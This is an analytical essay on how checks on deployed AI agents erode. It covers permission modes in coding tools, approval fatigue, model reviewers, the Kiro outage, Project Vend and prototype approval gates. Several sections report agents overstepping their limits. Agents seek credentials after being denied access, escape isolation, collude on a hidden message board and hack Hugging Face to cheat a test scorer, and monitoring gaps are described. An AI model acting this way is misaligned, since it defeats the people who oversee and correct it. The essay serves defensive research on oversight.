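Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's planning and building modes reach the same 537 outcomes, each of which one participant can bring about alone. OpenCode's guide, *Agents*, says the planning agent plans "without editing normal project files". Planning mode restricts the built-in editing tool but keeps general access to the command line, where an agent can do most of what it could do in building mode. The researchers tested OpenCode's standard settings, and users can add stricter rules.

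Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe Google's planning mode as read-only, with a subset of the usual tools. It removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. The mode protects the user by making outcomes unreachable rather than by adding a reviewer, so it changes System Authority but barely changes the average number of participants.

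Gemini CLI's optional model reviewer has the opposite effect, adding a required participant to nearly all outcomes without changing which ones are reachable. In default mode, 541 of the 552 outcomes gain one required participant, and the other eleven finish before the review. The average number of required participants therefore rises by 541/552, or 0.98. The user's approval is still necessary wherever it was before, so 473 outcomes now need the assistant, the reviewer and the user.

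These averages can mislead when comparing modes, because a mode can separate authority better by this measure while leaving the user with much less of it. With the reviewer on, the mode with the fewest prompts requires 1.993 participants on average, slightly more than the 1.857 that default mode requires without the reviewer. But a model then does almost all of the approving, so the user's own authority is 0.004, compared with 0.395 in default mode. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the model is, which the average does not take into account.

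### More agents without more checks

All three products let the main assistant hand work to other agents. These agents can affect authority in two different ways, and counting the agents would not distinguish between them.

Suppose agent A can delete a file alone. With authority replication, the operator adds agent B with the same permissions. Both then have a Principal Authority of 1, and a deletion still requires only one participant. A's score doesn't fall when B is added, because Principal Authority is not a share of a fixed total. If A instead needs B's approval for every deletion, neither can do it alone, so both score 1/2 and a deletion requires two participants. Chen and colleagues call this authority separation.

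The helpers that Codex creates are a case of replication. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, they inherit the session's sandbox settings, including choices the user makes while it is running, and up to six agent threads can be open at once by default. Each helper that Chen and colleagues examined has the same authority as the main assistant, 0.764 with approval on and 1.000 with full access. A user who turns on full access mid-session therefore gives it to every helper created afterwards. With approval on, the helpers still need a reviewer for the 279 outcomes, so replication does not remove that check.

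OpenCode gives agents with different job titles the same authority. Its Explore agent is meant to search and read code without editing files, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent and all the other helpers. Gemini CLI's agents differ more in authority. Its Generalist matches the main assistant wherever the Generalist is available. Its Investigator can bring about only 69 reading outcomes, for a score of 0.115, and the helper that answers questions about the product scores zero.

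Replication can also undo a separation that already exists. If the purchasing company added an emergency buyer whose orders skipped the judge, that agent and the executor could buy the $8,000 machine together. The judge's score would stay above zero because the planner's large orders would still need its review. But the number of participants required to buy the machine would drop from three to two. To notice this, the company would have to check that number as well as each agent's score.

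### What the scores leave out

The results depend on which outcomes are on the list. Of the 599 outcomes, 146 concern files and their contents, and only 57 concern identity and access. All outcomes are weighted equally, so reading two values from a table counts as much as replacing a password. If an update let the Codex assistant act alone on the ten most dangerous of the 279 reviewed outcomes, the average would fall only from 1.467 to 1.451. Chen and colleagues call equal weighting a convention and suggest others could weight outcomes by importance. A company would probably do better to watch a short list of serious outcomes individually.

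The researchers read each product's source code and ran controlled tests, but they may still have missed a route to some outcome. A missed route could mean that an outcome they recorded as unreachable can be reached, or that an outcome needs fewer participants than they thought. For any single outcome, then, the true check may be weaker than the published figure but not stronger. The researchers found cases in which an approval requirement was weaker than it appeared, and reported these privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September 2026.

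All three measures describe what participants could do, not what they usually do. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI from Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox allowed 9,280 and the model reviewer saw the remaining 720. The reviewer is necessary for 47% of reachable outcomes but took part in only about 7% of these actions, because most work involves outcomes that need no review. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures behaviour instead, recording how often models exceed their instructions, and finds that the lapses are persistent. When a model overstepped on a task at least once in four attempts, it did so in roughly 83–86% of attempts on average. What participants could do matters more for rare and serious abuses, because a good record offers little protection against the first one.

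A reviewer that always agrees, or that shares all of the assistant's mistakes, counts as a full participant and receives the same score as a careful one. A strict software rule adds nothing to the average, even though persuasion cannot change its decisions. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves to see which actions an approval would let through, so they did not test anyone's judgement. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. This may be reasonable, since most requests are probably harmless, and in OpenAI's tests with artificial cases it rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far. Human reviewers can have similarly high approval rates. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Amazon's coding agent approved 97.1% of requests over one week.

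The researchers also treated each configuration as fixed, so the scores leave out the power to change it. A Codex user whose approval is necessary for 279 outcomes can usually switch to full access and never see another request. The finance department's power over the purchasing pipeline is also missing from the scores. Leaving out the power to change configurations is the most serious omission for an inquiry into gradual consolidation, because the participant who chooses the configuration can change all the other scores.

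The published figures describe versions from August 2026. In October, GitHub (2026) made generally available a mode in which a model approves requests it considers clearly safe and passes the rest to the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with a second model reviewing actions in place of the user. The study included neither product, and later versions of the products it did include may score differently.

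### Measuring again after each change

Going out of date is less of a problem if the operator repeats the measurement. The two Codex modes already provide one before-and-after comparison, and the purchasing pipeline shows what a longer series might look like. Suppose the company tracks five outcomes:

- buying a $4,000 motor from any supplier;
- buying one $8,000 machine from an ordinary supplier;
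- buying one $50,000 machine from the supplier that later gets the exemption;
- buying one $50,000 machine from an ordinary supplier;
- making an odd $4,000 purchase that the finance manager never hears about.

The motor requires the cooperation of the planner and the executor, and each of the three machines also requires the judge's. At first, the hidden purchase also requires the monitor's cooperation, because the monitor would have to leave it off the Friday list.

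| State of the pipeline | Average participants required | Planner's authority | Judge's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 2.8 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Approval limit raised to $10,000 | 2.6 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Supplier exempted from review | 2.4 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Planner's and judge's notes merged | 2.4 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Monitor reports to the planner | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

The pipeline can bring about all five outcomes from start to finish, so System Authority stays at 1. No single change lowers the average by more than 0.2, so a manager who compared each version only with the one before might approve every step. But the judge has lost two-thirds of the authority it had in the pipeline as first built. The company should therefore keep the first measurement and compare every later version with it. It could also decide in advance how large a total fall would stop further changes.

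Merging the notes may have done the most damage, but it doesn't change the figures. The judge's approval is still necessary, but the planner now supplies the facts on which it is based. The company would catch this only if its list of outcomes included one such as "change the stock figure that the judge sees", which the planner could not do before the merger but can do alone afterwards. For the same reason, the list should include raising the approval limit, rewriting the judge's instructions and redirecting the monitor's reports. In this pipeline, these three outcomes amount to the power to change the rules. If the company counts the finance department as a participant, it will find that the department could bring about all three alone from the first day.

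Simpler methods of tracking changes miss different things. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines drift as a widening of an agent's range of actions without a matching recorded grant of authority. This definition would catch an agent that extends its own reach, but it would miss all four purchasing changes, because the finance department approved each of them. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a structured record of each agent's tools, permissions and approval requirements, which software compares after every update. They made 33 artificial changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, including removing approval steps, and the software identified the type of change every time. This is an easy test, since they made the changes in the same records that the software compares. Because such a record lists permissions, it would also show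 a difference between OpenCode's two modes, even though Chen and colleagues found none in the outcomes.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for AI agents and found explicit permissions in only 31 of them, about 0.5%. In most projects, a reviewer checking whether an agent's authority had grown would have no earlier record of that authority to compare against.

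Deciding when to measure also takes some care. An edit to the permission settings is the obvious occasion, but *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that replacing the model or the software around it can also make an earlier grant of permission out of date. Ordinary code changes can also widen an agent's access. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent adds a connection to an outside service and reuses a convenient credential that covers the whole workspace. The change looks like routine programming, but it gives the deployed agent access far beyond its current task. Measuring at fixed intervals would help with permissions that nobody changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, finds many ways to grant and check permissions but almost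 none to withdraw them or let them lapse.

Repeating the full study would take a lot of work, since testing 599 outcomes in 13 configurations meant 7,787 separate findings. A company with one pipeline and thirty serious outcomes would need only thirty findings after each change, and could automate many of the tests. Deciding who should run them is harder. A finance department that controls the list of outcomes could drop one shortly before making a change that affects it, and the scores would then show no loss. An outside auditor with the original list and the first results could spot the missing outcome, as long as the department cannot replace the auditor.

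## How checks on deployed agents loosen over time

A check can weaken while every permission stays the same, because the person who has to approve an action may stop reading the requests. Records of how people use agents can reveal this, but testing which actions need approval would not. Most of the public records are about coding agents, and many come from the companies that sell those agents.

### From approving to interrupting

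Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work), compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that users change strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

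But an interruption protects less than a refusal, which stops a command before it runs. An interruption comes after the agent has started working and depends on somebody watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. So users seem to have been steering the work more than guarding against overreach. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

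Some of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer manual approvals from the start.

### Approving without reading

Users who still receive approval requests rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published five months later, reports 97%, though the two figures may cover different users and requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so the high acceptance rates don't simply reflect a tendency to agree. A plan describes a whole piece of work, while permission requests concern single commands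 and can come dozens of times a day.

The later article also reports an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may already have been quicker to approve them. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

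For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, so a tool should not treat it as evidence of what the user wants in future.

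*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if users' attention runs out, asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. The refusal rates from the tester experiment give a rough illustration. Suppose one tool asks about every command, so the dangerous one arrives after 50 harmless ones and the user refuses it 5% of the time. Another tool asks only about commands that look risky. It misses one dangerous command in ten, but the user sees the rest while still alert and refuses 17% of them. The second tool therefore stops about 15% of dangerous commands, three times as many as the first, though both rates are low.

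Many users get rid of the requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These rules resemble the supplier's exemption in the purchasing pipeline, because a user who adds one to avoid a tiresome request also gives up the chance to refuse later ones.

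*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and approval requests that did not make an action's effects clear contributed to 31. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they leave out cases where nothing went wrong.

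### Handing approval to a model

Anthropic responded by having a second model handle most approvals. In auto mode, this model checks potentially damaging actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives a similar reason for automatic review at Cursor, another coding-tool company, which is that people stop reading requests after they have seen enough of them.

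This kind of swap takes authority from the user, as AuthorityLens measured in Codex, but it may still produce a better check. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so using both reviewers would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules users wrote to avoid approvals, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

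In March, the model did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. An agent could therefore get a large step past the check after the user had agreed only to a smaller one.

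Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. By August it had evidence that few users do so. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, it also reported serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which gives it a commercial reason to favour automatic approval.

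### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. During the first phase, employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, partly to curb discounts and free items. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to price nothing below a 50% margin.

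Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash, the manager, refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have thought the manager was an effective check.

Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. For example, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents wrongly agreed to go ahead, until another employee, who was outside the pipeline, pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

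Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and the inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could collect payment before ordering, but a human still had to make the purchases. Anthropic also credits the clear division of work between Claudius and a new agent that made custom merchandise. The company introduced newer models and several other tools during the same phase, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

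Anthropic reports only totals for Cash's approvals, not monthly changes, so we can't tell whether Cash became more lenient. The project does show that Cash's position as manager was insecure. During a vote on what to call the manager, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name. Claudius then mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should be manager, and announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive. The human overseers had to restore Cash to the job.

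### Kiro and the second approval

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, its coding agent, make changes to a service that shows customers their cloud-computing costs. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which changes like this would normally require.

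Amazon replied that a misconfigured role caused the interruption, and that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said the Financial Times's claim that a second incident had affected its cloud business was "entirely false". Amazon had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

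The two accounts differ mainly over whether to blame the AI. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing second approval mattered. Neither account explains how the engineer's permissions became so broad, so it is unclear whether a series of small changes had weakened the check or it had always been weak.

### Earned trust or erosion

People may have good reason to supervise an agent less as it improves. Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Mistakes are also often reversible.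 Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface as irreversible.

A rising approval rate can mean that the agent has improved or that the user has become less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's requests are bad and a careful user refuses all of them, approving 95%. Later the user approves 99%. The agent may have improved until only 1% of its requests are bad, with the user still refusing every one. Or 5% may still be bad, with the user now refusing only a fifth of them, so that four in every hundred requests are bad but approved.

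*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no sign that those who grant agents more autonomy are more careful elsewhere, as would be expected if experienced users had simply found a better way to supervise. More autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with extra safeguards in none of 110. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve some kinds of action without close review, at 70% against 43%. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, and the association remained.

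Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. If developers based their trust on an agent's record at each kind of work, the kind of work should probably explain more. But about 70% of the variation remains unexplained, and a single self-report survey cannot show whether anyone changed over time.

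Better evidence would follow the same users for months.

| What to record | Result if trust is earned | Result if attention is eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless test requests that look dangerous, repeated every few months | Stay about the same | Fall |
| Scrutiny after the agent makes a serious mistake | Rises for a while | Barely changes |
| Autonomy granted for each kind of work | Rises where the agent has done well | Rises everywhere |
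| Timing of interruptions | Mostly before damage | Mostly after damage |

A company could also run an experiment that randomly gives some users a less reliable agent in a safe test environment. If those users approve as many requests as the others do, their approval does not depend on how well the agent performs. Even when an agent has earned trust, users can loosen checks too much, just as voters can give up a check on their government because they like the current leader.

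### Agents that widened their own access

None of these records shows a deployed agent deliberately gathering power through a series of small, approved steps. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing models pursue goals of their own in practice. Its incident log instead described agents that overstepped while trying to finish a task, such as one that searched for other credentials after failing to get access.

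The closest case is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which involved agents in internal training and tests, not a released product. According to OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated first exchanged a message on 12 May and first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May. By 26 June, agents had administrator access to a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July, but agents regained internet access that day. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and by 19 July had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

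Staff from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They mainly wanted to fool the automated scorer of a security test, which many of them could not pass honestly. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the group.

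These agents deliberately gained access in steps, mostly to cheat on a test. But they broke through barriers rather than getting a series of reasonable requests approved, so the incident is only weak evidence about gradual consolidation through approved changes. Wijk and colleagues focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, so their conclusions about motive do not cover the first steps in May and June.

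An internal team at OpenAI noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but this early warning failed as a check because the leaders who responded to the service's failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions.

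In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used that July. OpenAI states in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) ran a similar test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found several new weaknesses, only some of which had fixes when METR published its results. One test of each company cannot show whether its monitoring had loosened or had always had these gaps.

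## Prototypes that separate proposing, approving and executing

Users can loosen the checks on most deployed agents because an approval is a click or a setting. Some engineers have instead built pipelines in which the model that proposes an action is technically unable to approve or execute it.

These prototypes mainly rely on a rule-based gate, ordinary software that checks each proposed action against written rules before it is carried out. In the usual arrangement, described in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the operator writes rules for each role, such as which addresses an agent may contact or a limit of three calls a minute, and the gate allows or denies each request. In the purchasing pipeline, a gate would compare the order's total with the approval limit, so persuasive wording from the planner could not change the result.

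A gate can also look up facts directly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests gates that read a simulated airline's database before an agent changes a booking, for example to check whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The gates caught a meaningful share of the cases where the agent would have broken the airline's policy without any visible error. But a gate can enforce only rules that someone has written down, so it could not check whether the factory really needs twelve pumps.

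### Approvals that cover one action

The most thoroughly measured prototype is Jing's September 2026 design, which has a planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor. It consists of 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules. The gate allows an action, denies it or refers it to a human, and denies it if the human doesn't answer. The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

Each approval covers one action. When the gate approves a file for the executor to run, it records a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. The executor recomputes the hash just before running the file and stops if the two hashes differ. It also marks the approval as used, so nobody can use it again.

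Jing added both features after tests failed without them. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could have a harmless file approved and then change its contents. Once the executor checked the contents too, the prototype blocked 90.3% of such tampering, up from 61.3%. A later version still let agents reuse some old approvals until Jing made each one single-use.

A single-use approval works like an expiry rule with the shortest possible term. If the gate wrongly approves something, the agent can take one bad action but gains no lasting power. By contrast, the purchasing company's exemption for its favourite supplier approved every future order in advance. *L3M* falls between the two. A human approves the exact contents of a build script, agents can then run it repeatedly, and any edit cancels the approval.

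### What the tests found

Jing ran 313 test cases on eight versions of the system. They included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate. The rest involved misused approvals or broken components. The main result covers 117 of the 122 attempts, because the other five could not have run on any version.

| Version | Harmful actions that succeeded | Share of 117 |
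|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate only | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The simple gate stopped 64 of these actions, and the rest of the four-role design stopped another 15. The operating system's sandbox, which restricts even actions the gate has approved, stopped 27 more. Much of the protection therefore came from making certain outcomes impossible, as Gemini CLI's planning mode does, and comparatively little came from the more elaborate division of roles. Jing warns against crediting the role design with the actions the sandbox stopped.

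The 7.7% figure relies on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 94 of the attempts on the real system, 66 gave a usable result and five of those succeeded (7.6%). The close match is partly luck, since the model had not predicted any of the five successes. Jing's direct comparison of 88 of the attempts, each run with and without the sandbox, is more convincing. Switching the sandbox off let through 45 attempts that it had blocked, and blocked none that it had let through. When Jing first tried running without the sandbox, two test cases reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

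The 7.7% also leaves out the 74 openly dangerous operations. In a separate measure, the full system wrongly permitted 23% of actions, which matches 17 of those 74. Both figures count an action as permitted if the system asks for human approval, because the agent might end up answering the request itself. This assumption is harsh, but perhaps only slightly, since Claude Code's users accept 97% of requests.

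The system refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate would have allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted changes in fewer folders. An operator annoyed by these refusals could correct the mismatch carefully, but it would be quicker to just widen the sandbox.

### Telling a model to ask first

A much simpler alternative is to instruct the model to seek approval before dangerous operations. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and tested each on 150 cases five times. Across all runs, the models let 78.1% of the dangerous operations through.

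This figure also appears to count a request for confirmation as a yes, so it overstates how often the models would have gone ahead without asking. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused outright but asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. The comparison with the gate is rough because the models saw only a sample of the cases.

The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. Each model answered the same case five times, and all five answers agreed in only 49–71% of cases, depending on the model. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a gate's rules must always give the same answer to the same input, because otherwise the system might block an action one day and allow it the next, and nobody could use the log to check that it had followed its rules.

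### Missing records

An auditor also needs a complete log. Jing's log recorded every step when one program wrote to it at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. A lock that made the programs take turns prevented the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

Agents in a pipeline normally write at the same time, so an honest monitor could miss almost a third of what happened and have no reason to suspect it. An engineer might also later remove the lock to speed things up.

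### Who the attacker is

Jing assumes that the attacker is the agent itself or someone who has taken control of it, and that this attacker cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log. It does not consider collusion among several agents. These limits are sensible for a first experiment, but they exclude the methods that capture relies on. Hungary's governing majority could amend the rules on who sat on the Constitutional Court and which cases it heard, so it did not have to trick the court.

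Someone with permission to edit the 17 rules can make a forbidden action legitimate with one edit, and the gate will then approve it every time. Jing stores fingerprints of the gate and the rule file where the agent cannot reach them, so an edit would be detectable, but this helps only if somebody other than the editor compares the fingerprints and can object. The longest test lasted 24 hours, and Jing leaves the question of how the rules and people's approvals would drift over weeks or months to future work.

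A gate that checks each action separately can also miss a harmful series. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of several payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it. Its gate can store values from earlier actions and use them in later checks. In the purchasing pipeline, a running monthly total for each supplier would catch the split pump order. The first $4,200 order would pass, but the second would bring the total to $8,400 and go to the judge. If two planners share the work, the gate also needs a record that covers both, which the design in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* includes.

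A running total of payments would still not show how far the rules had changed. If the finance department raised the cap twice, the gate would check the total against the latest cap.

### A pipeline in daily use

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a pipeline that runs on a commercial platform for managing chains of stores and other branches. A model called the Worker proposes actions, and a second model, the Critic, reviews them. Software called the ToolGateway is the only route to the company's real systems. For the riskiest tasks, a Verifier checks the result afterwards.

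Over four weeks and 537 real tasks, the rate of high-risk operations going ahead without review was 0.5%, compared with 6.3% without the Critic and 12.8% with a single agent. But this measure counts missing reviews, so removing the reviewer was almost certain to raise it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the Critic made good decisions.

Having the Critic review every task would have more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.041 to $0.098, and nearly doubled the waiting time. AgentRunner therefore sends 54.7% of tasks down a "Light" path with no Critic. Only 40.2% of tasks were requests for information, so roughly one task in seven seems to have skipped the Critic despite involving more than that.

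The system can move a task to a stricter path partway through, and the Worker cannot move it back. Administrators can still lower the level of review, and trusted users can override the Critic's veto with one click. If the Critic rates its own confidence below 0.6, its veto becomes only a warning. These exceptions are reasonable because the Critic wrongly objects in 5–8% of cases.

Pan and Hou also plan to have the system learn from its record. If a task that received full review turns out to have involved only reading data, similar tasks could get less review by default. The purchasing company used the same reasoning when it exempted a supplier with a spotless record, and the exemption later covered orders very different from the orders behind that record.

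### Designs modelled on governments

Jing's tests found four defects in the prototype that a design review had missed. One defect allowed an approval to be reused, but it looked like an ordinary pass until Jing tried to use the same approval twice. These findings are a reason for caution about more ambitious designs that are still largely unbuilt.

*AgentCity*, from April 2026, is meant for agents that belong to many owners and trade on the open internet, where no single operator could write everyone's rules. The agents legislate by proposing ways to divide a job, debating the proposals and ranking them in a vote. The winning proposal becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which is a public ledger shared among many computers. Software then executes the work within the contract's terms. Humans adjudicate by reviewing the evidence, freezing suspicious operations and penalising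 the owners of offending agents.

The agents may set only *operational parameters*, such as budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Humans set the *constitutional parameters*, including voting quorums, the minimum deposit for each agent and how fast an agent's reputation changes. This keeps agents from rewriting the standards by which others judge them. A constitutional rule also limits each agent to about 63% of the work, which still allows one agent to win most of it.

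Almost none of this had been tested when the paper appeared. Its experiments were still in progress, and only pilots with five agents and mock contracts were complete. The planned experiments will run economies of up to 1,000 agents. In one test, five agents will vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which the paper acknowledges is the easiest form of coordination to detect.

The design also assumes that four "clerk" agents are trustworthy. They register members, run the debates, supply the evidence and turn approved proposals into code. The clerks have no vote, but a captured clerk could shape what the voters know, much as the planner did when it supplied the judge's facts.

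*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a March 2026 working paper by one of the same researchers, uses the term "Logic Monopoly" for an agent's ability to plan, carry out and evaluate its own actions. It again proposes three branches, along with more than sixty specialised institutions. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a court run through rules on a blockchain. The evidence is a worked example of settling cross-border payments, which illustrates the design but doesn't test it.

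Hungary's Constitutional Court remained a separate institution throughout its capture, so the paper is too optimistic in claiming that placing overseers and the overseen in different institutions prevents regulatory capture. The paper's procedure for changing rules is also risky. After a failure, a political institution updates the rules for the whole network. This could fix a problem quickly, but if that institution were captured, its rules would spread everywhere at once.

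*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the separation of powers to the computer systems of a single large company. In its model, AAM/5C, one layer of agents proposes actions and a rule-based layer decides whether to allow them. For each sensitive action, a third layer issues a pass that expires in less than a second, and a final checkpoint compares the pass with the action. Goujon presents the model as conceptual and reports no test results, so its figures for speed and accuracy are targets.

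Goujon suggests that the company treat a deciding layer that never refuses anything as a warning that approval has become a facade, and that an auditor check for this every quarter. The suggestion would be useful in almost any pipeline, though a compliant deciding layer could still pass the check by refusing a few requests that nobody cares about.

Testing whether any of these designs resists slow capture would take long trials, perhaps in simulated governments like those other researchers have built from AI agents.

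### Who can change the rules

The prototypes and the paper designs mostly give the power to loosen rules to people.

| Design | Who can loosen the rules | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Jing | Whoever maintains the rule file | The agent |
| Pan and Hou | Administrators, trusted users and a coordinating agent | The Worker |
| *Trident* | The administrator | The agent and its user |
| *L3M* | The human who grants the first permissions | The agents |
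| *AgentCity* | A panel of at least five humans | The agents |
| Goujon | Two named employees together | The agents, or either employee alone |

This protects against an agent that tries to widen its own access, but much less against an operator. *Trident* has computer-checked proofs that every action it executes complies with the administrator's rules, but the proofs take those rules as given. *L3M* proves that an agent cannot skip review of certain irreversible actions under the default setting, but the human in charge (in the purchasing company, someone in the finance department) can switch review off.

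Only the prototypes in the last two rows of the table require several people to agree. *AgentCity* bars panel members with a stake in the case, limits how often the same person can decide alone, and makes each member put up a deposit they can lose for misconduct. For a job worth $1 million, each member of a five-person panel would put up $200,000. *AgentCity* estimates that a briber would have to cover four of these deposits, or $800,000, and concludes that bribery would be unprofitable. But the same panel can amend the constitution. An amendment that favoured one owner in every later job could be worth far more than $1 million, so the deposits may be too small to deter bribery over the most important decisions.

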